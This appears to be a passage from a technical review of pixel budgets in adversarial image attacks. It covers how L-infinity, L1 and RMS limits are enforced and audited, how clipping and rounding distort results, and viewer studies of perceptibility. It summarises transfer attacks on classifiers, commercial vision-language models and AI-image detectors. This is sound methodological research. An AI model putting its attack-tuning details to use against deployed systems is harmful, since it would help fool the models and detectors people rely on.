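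The two studies' findings are compatible. Zhao and colleagues showed that stronger attacks usually look worse when all attacks use a budget of 16 levels, which matters to anyone reading a ranking published at that budget. Dai and colleagues showed that an attacker who is free to lower ε can often get both higher success and a cleaner image. Within a single attack, though, reducing the budget still generally lowers success.

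Both studies rely mainly on computed measures of image quality. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that none of these measures fully matches human perception and say the next step is to test with people.

### Reducing RMS without reducing success

Dai and colleagues also developed a method, ST, that changes how an existing attack spends its budget. It subtracts a penalty for the largest single change from the attack's loss:

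maximise L(x + δ, y) − λ · (largest change in δ), with no coordinate of δ larger than ε

At each step, ST subtracts a correction from the attack's next move. The correction applies mainly to the coordinates that have already changed most, so fewer of them stay at the limit, ε. The largest change is usually still exactly ε, so the perturbation's L∞ norm is usually the same with or without ST.

RMS deviation does show the difference. The values below are again converted from average PSNR, all at a budget of 16 levels, and the success rates include the surrogate. DIM is another name for DI, GRA is another gradient-based attack, and MDCSMI is MI-FGSM with the step rule of MDCSMEF.

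| Attack | RMS without ST | RMS with ST | Success without ST | Success with ST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 9.5 | 7.5 | 32.0% | 32.3% |
| MI-FGSM | 11.5 | 8.6 | 42.9% | 44.2% |
| MDCSMI | 13.4 | 12.4 | 46.7% | 46.9% |
| DIM | 11.5 | 9.0 | 57.1% | 57.2% |
| GRA | 11.9 | 10.4 | 74.7% | 75.2% |
| MDCSMEF | 10.0 | 9.5 | 81.2% | 83.0% |
| OPS | 12.5 | 11.4 | 96.1% | 95.7% |

ST lowered the RMS deviation of every attack, by about a quarter for MI-FGSM. Success rates rose slightly in six cases and fell by less than half a percentage point in the seventh. Chen and colleagues had found that enlarging a perturbation improved its transfer, but these results show that part of an ordinary attack's perturbation contributes almost nothing to transfer and that researchers can remove it.

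The columns without ST also allow an approximate comparison at equal RMS. MI-FGSM, DIM and GRA all have an RMS between 11.5 and 11.9, yet their success rates range from 43% to 75%. MDCSMEF succeeds on 81% of images with a lower RMS than any of them. These RMS values are well below the 16-level ceiling, which left the attacks room to differ.

The gains from ST may be somewhat overstated, because Dai and colleagues chose the penalty strength that gave each attack the best image quality on the same 1,000 pictures they used for the results. Choosing it on a separate set of pictures would have given a cleaner test. The comparisons between attacks without ST don't have this problem.

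Reducing ε can also improve image quality, so the researchers checked whether ST had any benefit beyond that. At equal success rates, MI-FGSM had better image quality with ST than without it across the whole range of budgets. However, ST did little to reduce the budget needed. For about 50% success, MI-FGSM needed 20 levels with ST and 22 without it, while MDCSMEF needed 6 in both cases.

### When a smaller budget may not mean a smaller change

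Comparing attacks at the same success rate can mislead if only their pixel budgets are reported. Suppose that attack A needs a budget of 16 levels to reach a given success rate and has an RMS deviation of 9.6, or 60% of its budget, while attack B needs only 12 levels but uses all of them, for an RMS deviation of 12 (invented numbers). B needs a smaller budget than A but makes a larger overall change to the image.

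This uncertainty affects a result in *Boosting the Local Invariance for Better Adversarial Transferability* (Liu and Wang, 2025). Their method, LI-Boost, applies many random shifts of a few pixels to the perturbation while keeping the image fixed, and averages the resulting gradients to find a perturbation that still works when slightly out of place. They tested MI-FGSM with and without LI-Boost at budgets from 4 to 14 levels. Their average across models again included the surrogate, this time as one of nine.

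LI-Boost raised the attack success rate at every pixel budget. With budgets of 8, 10 and 12 levels, it outperformed plain MI-FGSM with a budget 2 levels larger. Liu and Wang interpret this as better use of the budget, not a benefit from larger perturbations.

They also ruled out extra computation as the explanation. LI-Boost computes 30 gradients per step, so they gave plain MI-FGSM 300 steps instead of 10 to match the total. The extra steps brought almost no improvement, and on Inception v3 the success rate fell from 34.5% to 30.4%.

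Size is harder to rule out, because a 2-level difference in budget is small compared with the differences in how much of their budget attacks use. In Dai and colleagues' tests at 16 levels, MI-FGSM had an RMS equal to 72% of its budget. The same ratio would give an RMS of 7.2 levels at a budget of 10. LI-Boost with a budget of 8 could have an RMS of up to 8, so its perturbations might be larger overall than those of the attack it beat. Averaging many gradients could make them larger if it makes the signs steadier from one step to the next. Measuring the RMS of the finished images at both budgets would settle the question.

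## Enforcing a pixel limit and checking the finished images

An attack may make large changes to single coordinates because it can't succeed without them, or only because it has no per-coordinate limit. Rerunning the attack with such a limit can distinguish these cases. A fair test applies the limit during the search, and the result is valid only if the finished images stay within it.

### Capping attacks that limit only the total change

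An L1 budget limits the sum of all the changes to an image but not the size of any single change. In *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (October 2026), Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat added a cap on each coordinate to three L1 attacks. APGD-L1 and SLIDE search for the most damaging perturbation within the budget, while FMN-L1 searches for the smallest total change that alters the label.

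In the main tests, the total change allowed on the 0 to 1 scale was 4 (1,020 levels) for the small CIFAR pictures and 20 (5,100 levels) for ImageNet photographs. An uncapped attack can reach 1,020 levels by changing four coordinates by the full 255 levels each, but it needs at least 64 coordinates if each can change by no more than 16 levels.

The researchers tried caps from 64 levels down to 2 on six ordinary classifiers, which made 18 combinations of model and attack. For each combination, they looked for the tightest cap that kept at least 95% of the uncapped success rate. They always found one at 32 levels or below. At these caps, the attacks kept a median of 97% of their success, while the largest change in a typical image fell by a median of 80%. Two of the 18 results are:

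| Dataset and model | Attack | Cap | Success without cap | Success with cap | Fall in largest change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | APGD-L1 | 16 levels | 96.0% | 92.7% | 80% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | FMN-L1 | 8 levels | 89.7% | 88.8% | 84% |

The 97% figure partly reflects the selection rule, which excluded any cap that kept less than 95%. The finding that no combination needed a cap above 32 levels is more informative. Tighter caps eventually reduced success. On ImageNet with ResNet-50, APGD-L1's success rate fell by 3.9 percentage points at a cap of 4 levels and by 10.7 at a cap of 2.

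A capped attack might have smaller peaks because it makes a smaller total change. To rule this out, Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat took each image that the capped attack had fooled and reran the uncapped attack on it with the same total change. For APGD-L1 on ImageNet, the median largest change was 4 levels with the cap and 117 without it. The uncapped attack succeeded on 97% of these images, so the same total change worked about equally well whether concentrated or spread out.

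RMS deviation would not have revealed the large peaks. With a total of 5,100 levels and no change above 255, the squared changes add up to at most 255 × 5,100. The RMS of a 224 by 224 colour picture is then at most

√(255 × 5,100 / 150,528) = 2.9 levels

A typical uncapped image in this test therefore had a largest change of seven times a 16-level budget and an RMS below 3.

Attacks sometimes seem to retain more of their success under a cap than they should because the uncapped search was weak. On the vision transformer ViT-B/16, APGD-L1 succeeded on 63.5% of images without a cap and 78.8% with a cap of 32 levels. Removing the cap, like raising the budget, could never make an ideal search do worse. On ResNet-50, running the search five times instead of once narrowed a similar gap from 4 points to 2. The SLIDE comparison mixes two changes because the researchers also changed its projection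 method when they added the cap.

### Adversarially trained models vary more

The effect of a cap was less predictable on models trained to resist attacks. On a model trained against L1 attacks, APGD-L1 kept 97% of its success at a cap of 32 levels. On a model trained against L1, L2 and L∞ attacks together, both APGD-L1 and SLIDE needed a cap of 64 levels to keep 95%.

The largest departure came from XCiT, a transformer trained against L∞ attacks. On both the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet versions, APGD-L1 kept 95% of its success only without a cap. SLIDE kept 95% with a cap of 64 levels on CIFAR-10 and 4 levels on ImageNet. Training against small changes to every coordinate may leave a model relatively more exposed to a few large ones, but the SLIDE results don't fit this explanation well.

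These results also depend on few successful images. APGD-L1 fooled the ImageNet version of XCiT on 20.8% of 731 images, or about 152. Losing eight of those would put the result below the 95% mark.

### Why clipping afterwards is an unfair test

A simpler experiment would run the attack without a cap and then clip every change that exceeds it. Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat compared this method with applying the cap throughout the search, using 4,750 CIFAR-10 images and a cap of 16 levels. Both methods produced images that satisfied the same limits.

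| Attack | Success when clipped afterwards | Success when limited during the search |
|---|---|---|
| APGD-L1 | 46.7% | 92.2% |
| FMN-L1 | 3.8% | 91.9% |

For FMN-L1, applying the limit during the search preserved 88 percentage points more success than clipping afterwards. Clipping removes part of the perturbation without making up for it elsewhere. Suppose an attack can make changes totaling 100 levels and puts 80 on one coordinate and 20 on another. Clipping both to 16 leaves a total of 32. A search that works within the limit can use all 100, for instance by changing six coordinates by 16 levels and a seventh by 4.

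To apply both limits at each step, the researchers project the perturbation to the nearest point that satisfies them. The projection subtracts the same amount, λ, from the size of every proposed change, sets any change smaller than λ to zero, and clips the rest to the cap. It chooses λ so that the total fits the budget. If the proposed changes are 80, 20, 10 and 6 levels, the total budget is 40 and the cap is 16, then λ is 4 and the result is 16, 16, 6 and 2. (The full method also keeps each coordinate within the valid pixel range.)

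The projection never enlarges a change. The attack redistributes the changes at the next step, when it computes a new gradient from the projected image and can increase the changes at coordinates that are still below the limit.

Clipping probably weakened FMN-L1 more than APGD-L1 because FMN-L1 looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label. Its images lie just beyond the point where the label changes, so removing even a small part of the perturbation can restore the correct label. APGD-L1 uses the available total perturbation to raise the loss further, which leaves more margin.

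An attack's success also depends on where it changes the image, even when the total change is fixed. *Don't Waste the Noise* (Shirian and Vadaei, 2026) limited the average change to 4 levels and gave each location its own cap, typically around 12 levels. It enforced these limits after every step, so the attack could adjust to them as it ran, which it couldn't do if it were clipped only at the end. The method also rewards changes to the parts of the picture to which the model is most sensitive. On ten robust models, it raised success by 2.5 to 17.7 percentage points over the best attack the paper had adapted to the same limits, without a larger total change.

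### The clipped Carlini–Wagner attack

Petrov and Hospedales (2019), in *Measuring the Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, used clipping to compare attacks whose perturbations differed in size by orders of magnitude. They ran FGSM, I-FGSM and the Carlini–Wagner attack with settings that produced large changes, then clipped the finished images to a series of L∞ limits and rounded every coordinate to an integer. They used 496 photographs that all five of their classifiers had labelled correctly with at least 98% confidence.

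The table shows the results for each attack's best surrogate. The averages include the surrogate itself, so they aren't pure transfer rates.

| Limit in levels | FGSM | I-FGSM | Carlini–Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 49% | 48% | 48% |
| 20 | 63% | 70% | 62% |
| 40 | 77% | 86% | 77% |
| 60 | 87% | 89% | 85% |

Clipping afterwards is a fair way to limit FGSM, because FGSM moves every coordinate by the same amount in one step. Clipping a 100-level change to 20 levels gives the same image as running FGSM with a budget of 20.

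The other two attacks computed most of their gradients at points that could lie far outside the final limit. The Carlini–Wagner attack also minimised L2 distance, so its search did not account for an L∞ limit. Its 62% at 20 levels was measured after clipping, and the same loss could perform differently in a search confined to 20 levels. The table therefore can't establish that the Carlini–Wagner attack transfers less well than I-FGSM at that budget.

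Clipping may have done less damage here than it did to FMN-L1. Petrov and Hospedales used a high confidence setting, which makes the attack continue well past the point where the label changes. If most changes exceeded the limit, clipping would leave most coordinates exactly at the limit and preserve only the direction of each change. That could explain why the clipped Carlini–Wagner images performed so much like FGSM images. An RMS close to each limit would support this explanation.

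### Missing projections and size penalties

A limit that never takes effect is a more serious problem than one applied too late. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025) documents such a case in code that Zhang and colleagues used in 2024 to attack a defence that combines a model's predictions for a picture at several resolutions. The stated budget was 8 levels, but an implementation error allowed changes of up to 160, twenty times the limit.

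One of Fort's examples has a largest change of 83 levels and a clearly visible pattern. Fort had helped design the defence and so had an interest in the outcome, but anyone with the original and altered images can check the size of the changes. An RMS above 8 would have proved that the attack exceeded the 8-level limit. Measuring how much this error raised the success rate requires running the attack again within the limit.

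A penalty on size can cause a similar discrepancy if someone treats it as a limit. In the 2018 study *Robust Adversarial Learning via Sparsifying Front Ends*, the Carlini–Wagner L2 attack reduced a digit classifier's accuracy to 0.92%, but 94.18% of the altered images exceeded the study's L∞ budget of 0.2 on the 0 to 1 scale, or 51 levels. Counting those images as failures would reduce the success rate from about 99% to at most 5.8%.

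Neither figure measures how vulnerable the classifier is at a budget of 51 levels. The higher one includes images that exceed the budget, and the lower one comes from an attack that wasn't designed to stay within it. An attack with an L∞ projection would measure this properly.

### Budgets on the wrong scale

Software often rescales pixel values before they reach the model, which changes how large a perturbation a given ε allows. The table shows the effect of entering 16/255, or about 0.063, without adjusting it to the new scale.

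| Scale of the inputs | One unit in levels | Largest change allowed by 16/255 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 255 | 16 levels |
| −1 to 1 | 127.5 | 8 levels |
| 0 to 1, then divided by a standard deviation of 0.225 | 57.4 | 3.6 levels |
| 0 to 255 | 1 | 0.06 levels |

In every row but the first, the attacker gets less than the declared 16 levels. A scale error can therefore weaken an attack and make a defence look better than it is. The opposite error can remove the limit, as when ε is 16 on inputs that run from 0 to 1, where no coordinate can move by more than 1.

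*When Fusion Helps and When It Breaks* (Ma, 2026), a study of models that read financial charts as images, defines the budget on the raw 0 to 1 scale and converts it for models with standardised inputs. If the software divides a channel by its standard deviation σ, the correct budget for that channel is ε/σ. Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat avoid the conversion by placing the rescaling inside the classifier, so the attack always works on the 0 to 1 scale.

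Step lengths need the same care because input scales differ between models. Petrov and Hospedales give one I-FGSM step length, 1, for both the VGG and Inception models. One unit is one intensity level for the VGG models but 127.5 levels for the Inception models, whose inputs run from −1 to 1. If Petrov and Hospedales used the same number for both, each step on an Inception model covered half the intensity scale, which might partly explain why images made on the Inception models transferred less well.

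### Resizing after the attack

Resizing two images the same way also resizes the difference between them. Bilinear resizing computes each new value as a weighted average of nearby pixels, so it can't increase the largest change. It often reduces that change, since neighbouring changes of +16 and −16 average to zero.

Bicubic resizing, however, can increase the largest pixel change because some of its weights are negative. In a common version, the weights at a point halfway between pixels are −1/16, 9/16, 9/16 and −1/16. If the changes have the same signs as the weights, the largest change grows by a factor of 1.25 in each direction, or about 1.56 overall. A 16-level change could then become 25 levels. That alignment would be unusual, but because it is possible, a projection before bicubic resizing doesn't guarantee that the finished image meets the budget.

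The original also has to go through the same crop and resize as the altered image, because even a slight misalignment could account for most of the measured difference between them. *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues, 2026) compared its 8-level attack with some harmless edits. The attacked images had an average SSIM of 0.892, while cropping two pixels and resizing lowered SSIM to 0.696.

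### Rounding when images are saved

Most attacks calculate with fractions of a level, but an ordinary 8-bit file stores whole levels. If the original and the budget are both in whole levels, rounding to the nearest level can't push a change over the budget. With a budget of 8, for instance, a change of 7.8 levels becomes 8. But rounding can push a change over a fractional budget. A budget of 0.03 on the 0 to 1 scale is 7.65 levels, and a change of 7.65 rounds to 8.

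Rounding can also add as much as half a level if the comparison uses an original with fractional values, such as a freshly resized one. This might explain a small excess in *Imperceptible Adversarial Attack via Invertible Neural Networks* (2022), which reports an L∞ size of 0.0172, or 4.4 levels, at a budget of 4. At a budget of 16, the measured size was only 8.5 levels. The attack succeeded on every image at both budgets, so the larger budget overstates the change it needed.

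Saving a picture as an ordinary 8-bit file rounds each pixel value to a whole level, which erases any change smaller than half a level. Li, He and colleagues developed a variant of their attack, AdvAD-X, that alters only the decimal places of pixel values. They report that it has high success on unrounded data, which they describe as an ideal scenario.

As with a cap, rounding works better during the search than at the end. Zhang, Avrithis and colleagues (2019), in *Walking on the Edge*, tested both on ImageNet with their own minimum-distance attack, using 100 gradient computations per image. Rounding at the end gave an average L2 distortion of 1.43 on the 0 to 1 scale. Rounding after every step reduced this to 0.32, because later steps could compensate for the rounding errors. Adjusting the length of each step to allow for rounding reduced it to 0.28. All three versions succeeded on every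 image, so the success rate did not reflect the fivefold difference in distortion.

### How often published attacks exceed their budgets

Fort's note is the clearest documented case of a published attack far exceeding its stated limit. The earlier comparison of commercial models differs in that it listed AdvDiffVLM, an unrestricted attack, under a 16-level budget even though its perturbations averaged about 24 levels. The small excess at a budget of 4 levels may just be rounding.

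The problem's frequency is unknown, and a few cases can't establish it. Readers can't detect a violation if a paper reports only ε and a success rate. Errors that make the change too small are even less likely to attract attention, because the images look normal and the attack seems weak.

### Measuring the saved images

Some 2026 studies check the finished images instead of relying on the attack's settings. Khanmohammadi and colleagues attacked the confidence that vision-language models express in their answers, without changing the answers. They projected the image at every step and stored the results in 8-bit form. They then checked all 120,000 stored images and found that none exceeded the budget of 8 levels.

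The audit also found that 7,370 images, or 6.1%, were identical to the originals. For 328 of them, the search found no usable change and returned the original. For the other 7,042, rounding erased the perturbation it had found. The largest change in each remaining image averaged between 7.6 and 7.9 levels, depending on the model and dataset. These figures show that the images met the budget, but not how much of it the attack used across the whole image, because the study doesn't report RMS.

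The researchers also reran the models on the final images, because rounding can alter an attack's effect as well as its size. In the main test, they excluded the 41 of 12,000 images that no longer produced exactly the original answer.

*Representational Geometry as a Diagnostic for Adversarial Robustness* (2026) lists the average L1, L2 and L∞ sizes of its image perturbations beside the declared budgets. Readers can calculate an RMS from the L2 figures, but they would need the maximum L∞ over the whole set to check whether every image stayed within the pixel limit.

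A short check based on these practices would cover most of the errors described above:

1. State the budget in levels and say which version of the picture it applies to, such as the 224 by 224 crop that enters the model. Carlini and colleagues likewise ask researchers to define precisely what an attacker may do.
2. Save each altered image in a lossless 8-bit format such as PNG. Save the original after the same crop and resize. JPEG compression would add changes of its own.
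3. Load both files again and convert the values to signed numbers before subtracting. In unsigned 8-bit arithmetic, 100 − 103 can wrap around to 253, which would turn a change of 3 levels into an apparent change of 253.
4. For every image, record the largest change, the RMS and the number of coordinates over budget. Count unchanged images separately, since they lower the average size.
5. Run the target model on the reloaded files, and count a success only if the image causes the intended error and meets the budget. Keep the result for each image, because Carlini and colleagues advise comparing success rates image by image rather than as averages over the dataset.
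6. If any image exceeds the budget, correct the projection and run the attack again. Clipping the saved images would make them comply, but their success rate could greatly understate what the attack can do within the limit.

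## Whether a pixel budget keeps changes invisible

An image can pass every check in the previous section and still look altered, because a pixel budget only limits how much the pixel values change. Researchers often describe perturbations within the budget as imperceptible, but only tests with people can show what people notice.

### Why researchers limit the largest change

An early argument for the L∞ budget rests on the limited precision of digital images. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy pointed out in 2014 that an 8-bit file discards any difference smaller than one level. If no pixel value changes by more than the file or the camera can record, the two pictures are the same for practical purposes, and a classifier that gives them different labels has made a mistake. This argument fits the one-level change in their GoogLeNet demonstration but doesn't cover a change of 16 levels, which any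 8-bit file preserves.

Larger budgets rest on a looser assumption, that a small enough change leaves a picture's true class the same, so the classifier's answer should stay the same too. Carlini and colleagues, including Goodfellow, Kurakin and Mądry, who had helped establish L∞ budgets, spelled this out in 2019. The L∞ budget limits the change to each coordinate separately. An attacker can't paint even a thin black stripe across a white wall, because each pixel in the stripe would have to change by 255 levels. Mądry and colleagues adopted the budget in 2017 as a simple stand-in for visual similarity and left fuller measures to later research.

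The L∞ budget is also easy to enforce because each coordinate can be clipped separately, whereas the L1 projection in the previous section requires finding one λ for the whole image. A fixed ε also makes results easier to compare, because every attack searches the same set of permitted images. Carlini and colleagues value the precision of a fixed budget, because the worst loss an attacker can cause within it is a definite quantity, even though researchers can usually only approximate it.

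These practical advantages hold at any ε. Whether the changes stay out of sight depends on the value that researchers choose.

### The usual budget for ImageNet photographs

Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019) wrote in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization* that a pixel budget of 16/255 had become the norm for judging robustness on ImageNet, but they thought it was too large. Their own model kept 47% accuracy under a strong direct attack at 4/255, while none of the three training methods they compared kept more than 7.5% at 16/255.

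Researchers studying transfer attacks have kept the larger value for longer. Wang and colleagues still described 16/255 as common practice in their 2026 review, and it is the default in Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*, a study of attacks on commercial models that accept images. Some recent papers use smaller budgets. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* used 4/255 in its main transfer tests. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability*, used 4/255 for untargeted attacks but kept 16/255 for targeted ones.

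Redgrave and Czajka (2025) note in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* that the value in between, 8/255, is typical in tests of defended models. There is less evidence that it is a standard for transfer attacks. The usual budget therefore differs by task more than it has fallen over time from 16 to 8 to 4.

Zheng and colleagues say a pixel budget is needed to keep changes imperceptible, but that can't explain why they use two different budgets. The same change is equally visible whether the attacker wants one particular wrong label or any wrong label. They probably give targeted attacks the larger budget because those attacks are harder to transfer.

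Lowering the budget can reduce an attack's success rate by a little or a lot, depending on the target model. Zhao, Li and colleagues tested M-Attack-V2, a newer version of M-Attack, on two commercial models at three budgets. Its success rates were 57% and 20% at 4 levels, 98% and 69% at 8, and 100% and 94% at 16. Reducing the budget from 16 to 8 lowered the success rate by 2 percentage points on one model and 25 on the other.

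### Bird photographs with and without perturbations

Redgrave and Czajka recruited 330 people through Prolific, an online panel, and showed each of them 50 images of birds at 224 by 224 pixels. Each set contained ten photographs, both untouched and altered with budgets of 1, 2, 4 and 8 levels. Participants first saw two examples, one pairing an untouched picture with an 8-level version and the other pairing one with a 1-level version. They then decided whether each image in their set was perturbed.

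They almost always missed the smallest changes. They spotted a majority of the images at 4 levels and over 80% at 8 levels.

Four in five of the images were perturbed, so someone who always answered "perturbed" would have been right 80% of the time. But the participants must have been responding to something they could see at 8 levels, because someone who always gave that answer would also have flagged the images at 1 level.

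Redgrave and Czajka conclude that small budgets deserve more attention, since a human operator could catch many of the larger attacks but not the smallest. In their tests, an ordinary ResNet-50 trained on the same bird dataset classified 73.7% of untouched images correctly, but only 0.15% after a direct attack with a budget of 1 level. An attacker with full access to an undefended model therefore has little need for visible changes. They are needed mainly when an attack made on one model is used against another, or when the target model was trained to resist attacks.

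### One attack at 8 and 16 levels

Zhao, Li and colleagues ran a smaller study with M-Attack-V2. Participants saw 50 images in random order, half of them altered, and labelled each one "perturbed" or "clean". The results are averages over ten groups of users.

| Budget in levels | Altered images flagged | Untouched images flagged by mistake | Correct answers overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 27.4% | 6.9% | 60.3% |
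| 16 | 42.0% | 2.0% | 70.0% |

Guessing would give 50% correct answers, so the participants could partly tell the images apart at both budgets. The researchers stress that participants did not flag 58% of the altered images at 16 levels. But the participants flagged only 2% of the untouched images, which suggests they answered "perturbed" only when they felt sure.

Signal detection theory, a standard tool in the study of perception, separates what people can see from how willing they are to report it. Its measure of sensitivity is

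d′ = z(share of altered images flagged) − z(share of untouched images flagged)

where z converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve. A viewer who can't tell the two kinds of image apart has a d′ of 0. For M-Attack-V2, d′ is about 0.9 at 8 levels and 1.9 at 16. A viewer with the same sensitivity but no preference for either answer would be right about 67% of the time at 8 levels and 82% at 16. These are rough estimates, because they rest on group averages and assume normal curves. Still, they show that a flag rate of 42% can understate how visible a perturbation is.

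### Four attacks with the same budget

In a separate test, Zhao, Li and colleagues showed ten participants 40 perturbed images each, ten from each of four attacks, all with a pixel budget of 16 levels. They falsely told the participants that exactly half were perturbed and asked them to pick the 20 that looked most perturbed.

| Attack | RMS in levels | Share of images picked |
|---|---|---|
| AnyAttack | 14.5 | 84% |
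| SSA-CWA | 15.3 | 54% |
| M-Attack-V2 | 11.2 | 32% |
| M-Attack | 9.2 | 30% |

The RMS values are converted from the L2 figures in the study's main experiment, assuming the study divided those figures by the number of coordinates, as the earlier M-Attack study appears to have done.

The percentages in this test rank the attacks but don't measure how often people detect the perturbations. Every participant had to pick half the images, so the four shares must average 50% however visible the perturbations are. If AnyAttack's images had looked less altered, the participants would have had to pick more images from the other attacks. M-Attack's 30% therefore means its images looked less altered than the rest, and it can't be compared with the 42% from the first test.

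The ranking does show that attacks within the same budget of 16 levels can produce images that look very different from one another. The viewer test by Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, in which attacks that use a generator network looked worst, also supports this.

### Side-by-side ratings

In *On the Robustness of Human Pose Estimation*, Shah, Jain and colleagues (2019) attacked systems that locate a person's joints in a photograph. They then showed 36 people 31 pairs of images, the original on the left and the altered one on the right. Participants rated each pair 1 if they saw no difference, 2 if they saw a difference that wasn't annoying, and 3 if the difference was annoying. The researchers left out budgets below one level because a screen that shows only whole levels would lose the change.

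The study estimates how often viewers would see a difference by fitting a normal curve to the ratings. The mean rating provides a check that doesn't need a curve. The mean of 1.96 is 0.96 above 1, the rating for "no difference", so between 48% and 96% of the ratings reported a difference. The share would be 48% if all of those ratings were 3, and 96% if they were all 2.

| Budget in levels | Mean rating | Study's estimate of a visible difference | Range implied by the mean |
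|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.14 | 1.0% | 7–14% |
| 2 | 1.15 | 1.1% | 8–15% |
| 4 | 1.44 | 17.3% | 22–44% |
| 8 | 1.96 | 47.9% | 48–96% |
| 16 | 2.54 | 77.9% | 77–100% |
| 32 | 2.86 | 97.8% | 93–100% |

At 4 levels and below, the study's estimates are too low to be consistent with its own mean ratings. The fitted curve seems to count only scores above 2 as visible, although a rating of 2 already means the viewer saw a difference. The mean ratings are the better evidence, and they rise with each increase in ε.

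The study included no pairs of identical images, so some of the differences people reported at 1 level may have been imaginary, and there is no way to tell how many.

### Why the viewer studies disagree

At a budget of 8 levels, viewers flagged over 80% of the bird images but only 27.4% of the M-Attack-V2 images. The bird study's participants must have found the changes easier to see, because a greater readiness to answer "perturbed" can hardly explain the gap alone. By the sensitivity formula, a viewer with a d′ of 0.9 could flag 80% of the altered images only by also flagging nearly half of the untouched ones. The bird study's participants rarely flagged images at a budget of 1 level, so they can hardly have flagged that many untouched images.

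The task probably helped the participants notice the changes. Before they began, they had seen an 8-level example beside an untouched picture, so they knew what kind of pattern to look for. They also saw each bird five times at different strengths and could compare the versions from memory. Zhao, Li and colleagues used equal numbers of altered and untouched images and don't describe any training examples.

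The images differed as well. M-Attack-V2 had an average RMS of about 6.4 levels at a budget of 8, while Redgrave and Czajka don't report how much of the budget their perturbations used. Bird photographs also often have a smooth sky or a blurred background, where noise is easier to see. The pose-estimation study also made the task easier by placing the original next to the altered image, so viewers didn't have to judge whether a single picture looked natural.

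Screens could explain some of the remaining difference, since a faint pattern that is visible on a large, bright monitor might be invisible on a phone. None of the studies describes the displays, the viewing distance or the size at which the images appeared.

All the participants knew they were looking for alterations, and someone scrolling past the same pictures would probably notice fewer. But a budget of 8 or 16 levels does not reliably hide changes from attentive viewers, and the share they detect depends heavily on the attack and the task.

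### LPIPS and SSIM at 8, 16 and 32 levels

Viewer studies cover at most a few thousand images, while computed measures can cover a whole dataset. In *RAID*, Eddoubi, Ricker and colleagues (2025) built a test set for programs that detect AI-generated images. They attacked 24,000 real and generated images at three budgets. The table gives the average difference between each altered image and its original, with the standard deviation across images.

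| Budget in levels | LPIPS (lower is more similar) | SSIM (higher is more similar) |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.09 ± 0.07 | 0.85 ± 0.07 |
| 16 | 0.24 ± 0.13 | 0.63 ± 0.12 |
| 32 | 0.40 ± 0.16 | 0.47 ± 0.13 |

Both measures get worse as the budget grows, but both vary widely between images. At 8 levels, an image one standard deviation above the mean has an LPIPS of 0.16, while at 16 levels, an image one standard deviation below the mean has an LPIPS of 0.11. A 16-level attack therefore does less measured damage to some images than an 8-level attack does to others.

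The step size also changed. The attack took ten steps at every budget, but each step was about 2.6 levels long at a budget of 8 and 7.7 levels at 16 and 32. Longer steps may have pushed more coordinates to the limit and added to the jump between 8 and 16.

Eddoubi and colleagues decline to call any of these perturbations imperceptible, because LPIPS and SSIM measure the distance between images, and there is no agreed distance at which people begin to notice a change. Their caution is justified, since the harmless two-pixel crop that Khanmohammadi and colleagues tested lowered SSIM more than the average 8-level attack in RAID did.

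In the same study, larger budgets made the attack more effective against detectors it had not used. The perturbations reduced a standard score for separating real from generated pictures by 65% at a budget of 8 levels, 79% at 16 and 87% at 32. Doubling the budget from 8 to 16 increased the reduction by 14 percentage points, while average LPIPS in the released images nearly tripled.

### When 16 levels changes what a picture contains

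Qin and colleagues illustrated their objection to 16/255 with a photograph of a bobsled. An attack at that budget erased the curb on the right of the picture and added faint shapes to the white background. The researchers took this as a sign that 16 levels is too much, because a robustness test should use changes that barely affect what people see.

A limit of 16 levels can erase an object because the attacker can change both sides of an edge. If a grey curb has a value of 150 and the snow beside it 180, raising the curb by 15 levels and lowering the snow by 15 gives both a value of 165. With a budget of 16, an attacker can remove any edge with a contrast of up to 32 levels, about an eighth of the scale. The attacker can also draw a shape on a pure white background by darkening a patch from 255 to 239. On a screen with a typical gamma of 2.2, the patch emits about 13% less light than its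 surroundings.

The bobsled is only one picture, and the researchers judged it themselves. The model they attacked may also have contributed to the result, because they had trained it to resist perturbations of this size. Weak noise is less likely to fool such a model, so the attack may have succeeded only by adding recognisable parts of other objects.

Even so, the example weakens the main argument for the budget, which assumes that no permitted change alters the true class. The picture still shows a bobsled after the curb is removed. But an attack that can remove one object and sketch another is not limited to noise that people would overlook, and it could make the right label uncertain in some pictures.

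### Equal limits on smooth and textured areas

An L∞ budget sets the same limit for every pixel, but people notice changes more in some parts of a picture than in others. In Wang and Bovik's example, uniform noise looked severe on faces and was hardly visible in textured areas. This applies directly to perturbations under an L∞ budget.

The formula for SSIM puts numbers on the difference. Suppose an attack adds or subtracts n levels at each pixel of a patch, in a pattern unrelated to the picture and with an average of zero. The brightness part of SSIM stays at about 1, and the rest is

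(2s² + 58.5) / (2s² + n² + 58.5)

where s is the standard deviation of the original pixel values in the patch. The constant 58.5 is part of the standard formula for 8-bit images and keeps the result stable when s is small.

| Patch | Standard deviation s | SSIM after a change of 8 levels | SSIM after a change of 16 levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth, such as clear sky | 2 | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| Textured, such as gravel | 40 | 0.98 | 0.93 |

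By this measure, a 16-level change to gravel does far less damage than an 8-level change to sky. A single ε for the whole picture is therefore too loose in smooth areas, too strict in textured ones, or both. RMS doesn't help, since it equals n in both patches.

### Large changes with little visible distortion

Sharma and Chen's MNIST images raise a different objection, because they looked mild despite far exceeding the L∞ limit. Their attack, EAD, penalises the perturbation's L1 and L2 sizes, so it tends to make a few large changes and leave most of the image alone, whereas PGD spreads its changes over the whole image. The table shows some of their results for untargeted transfer from three ordinary models to one trained against L∞ attacks. The sizes are averages over the successful images, with L2 converted to RMS.

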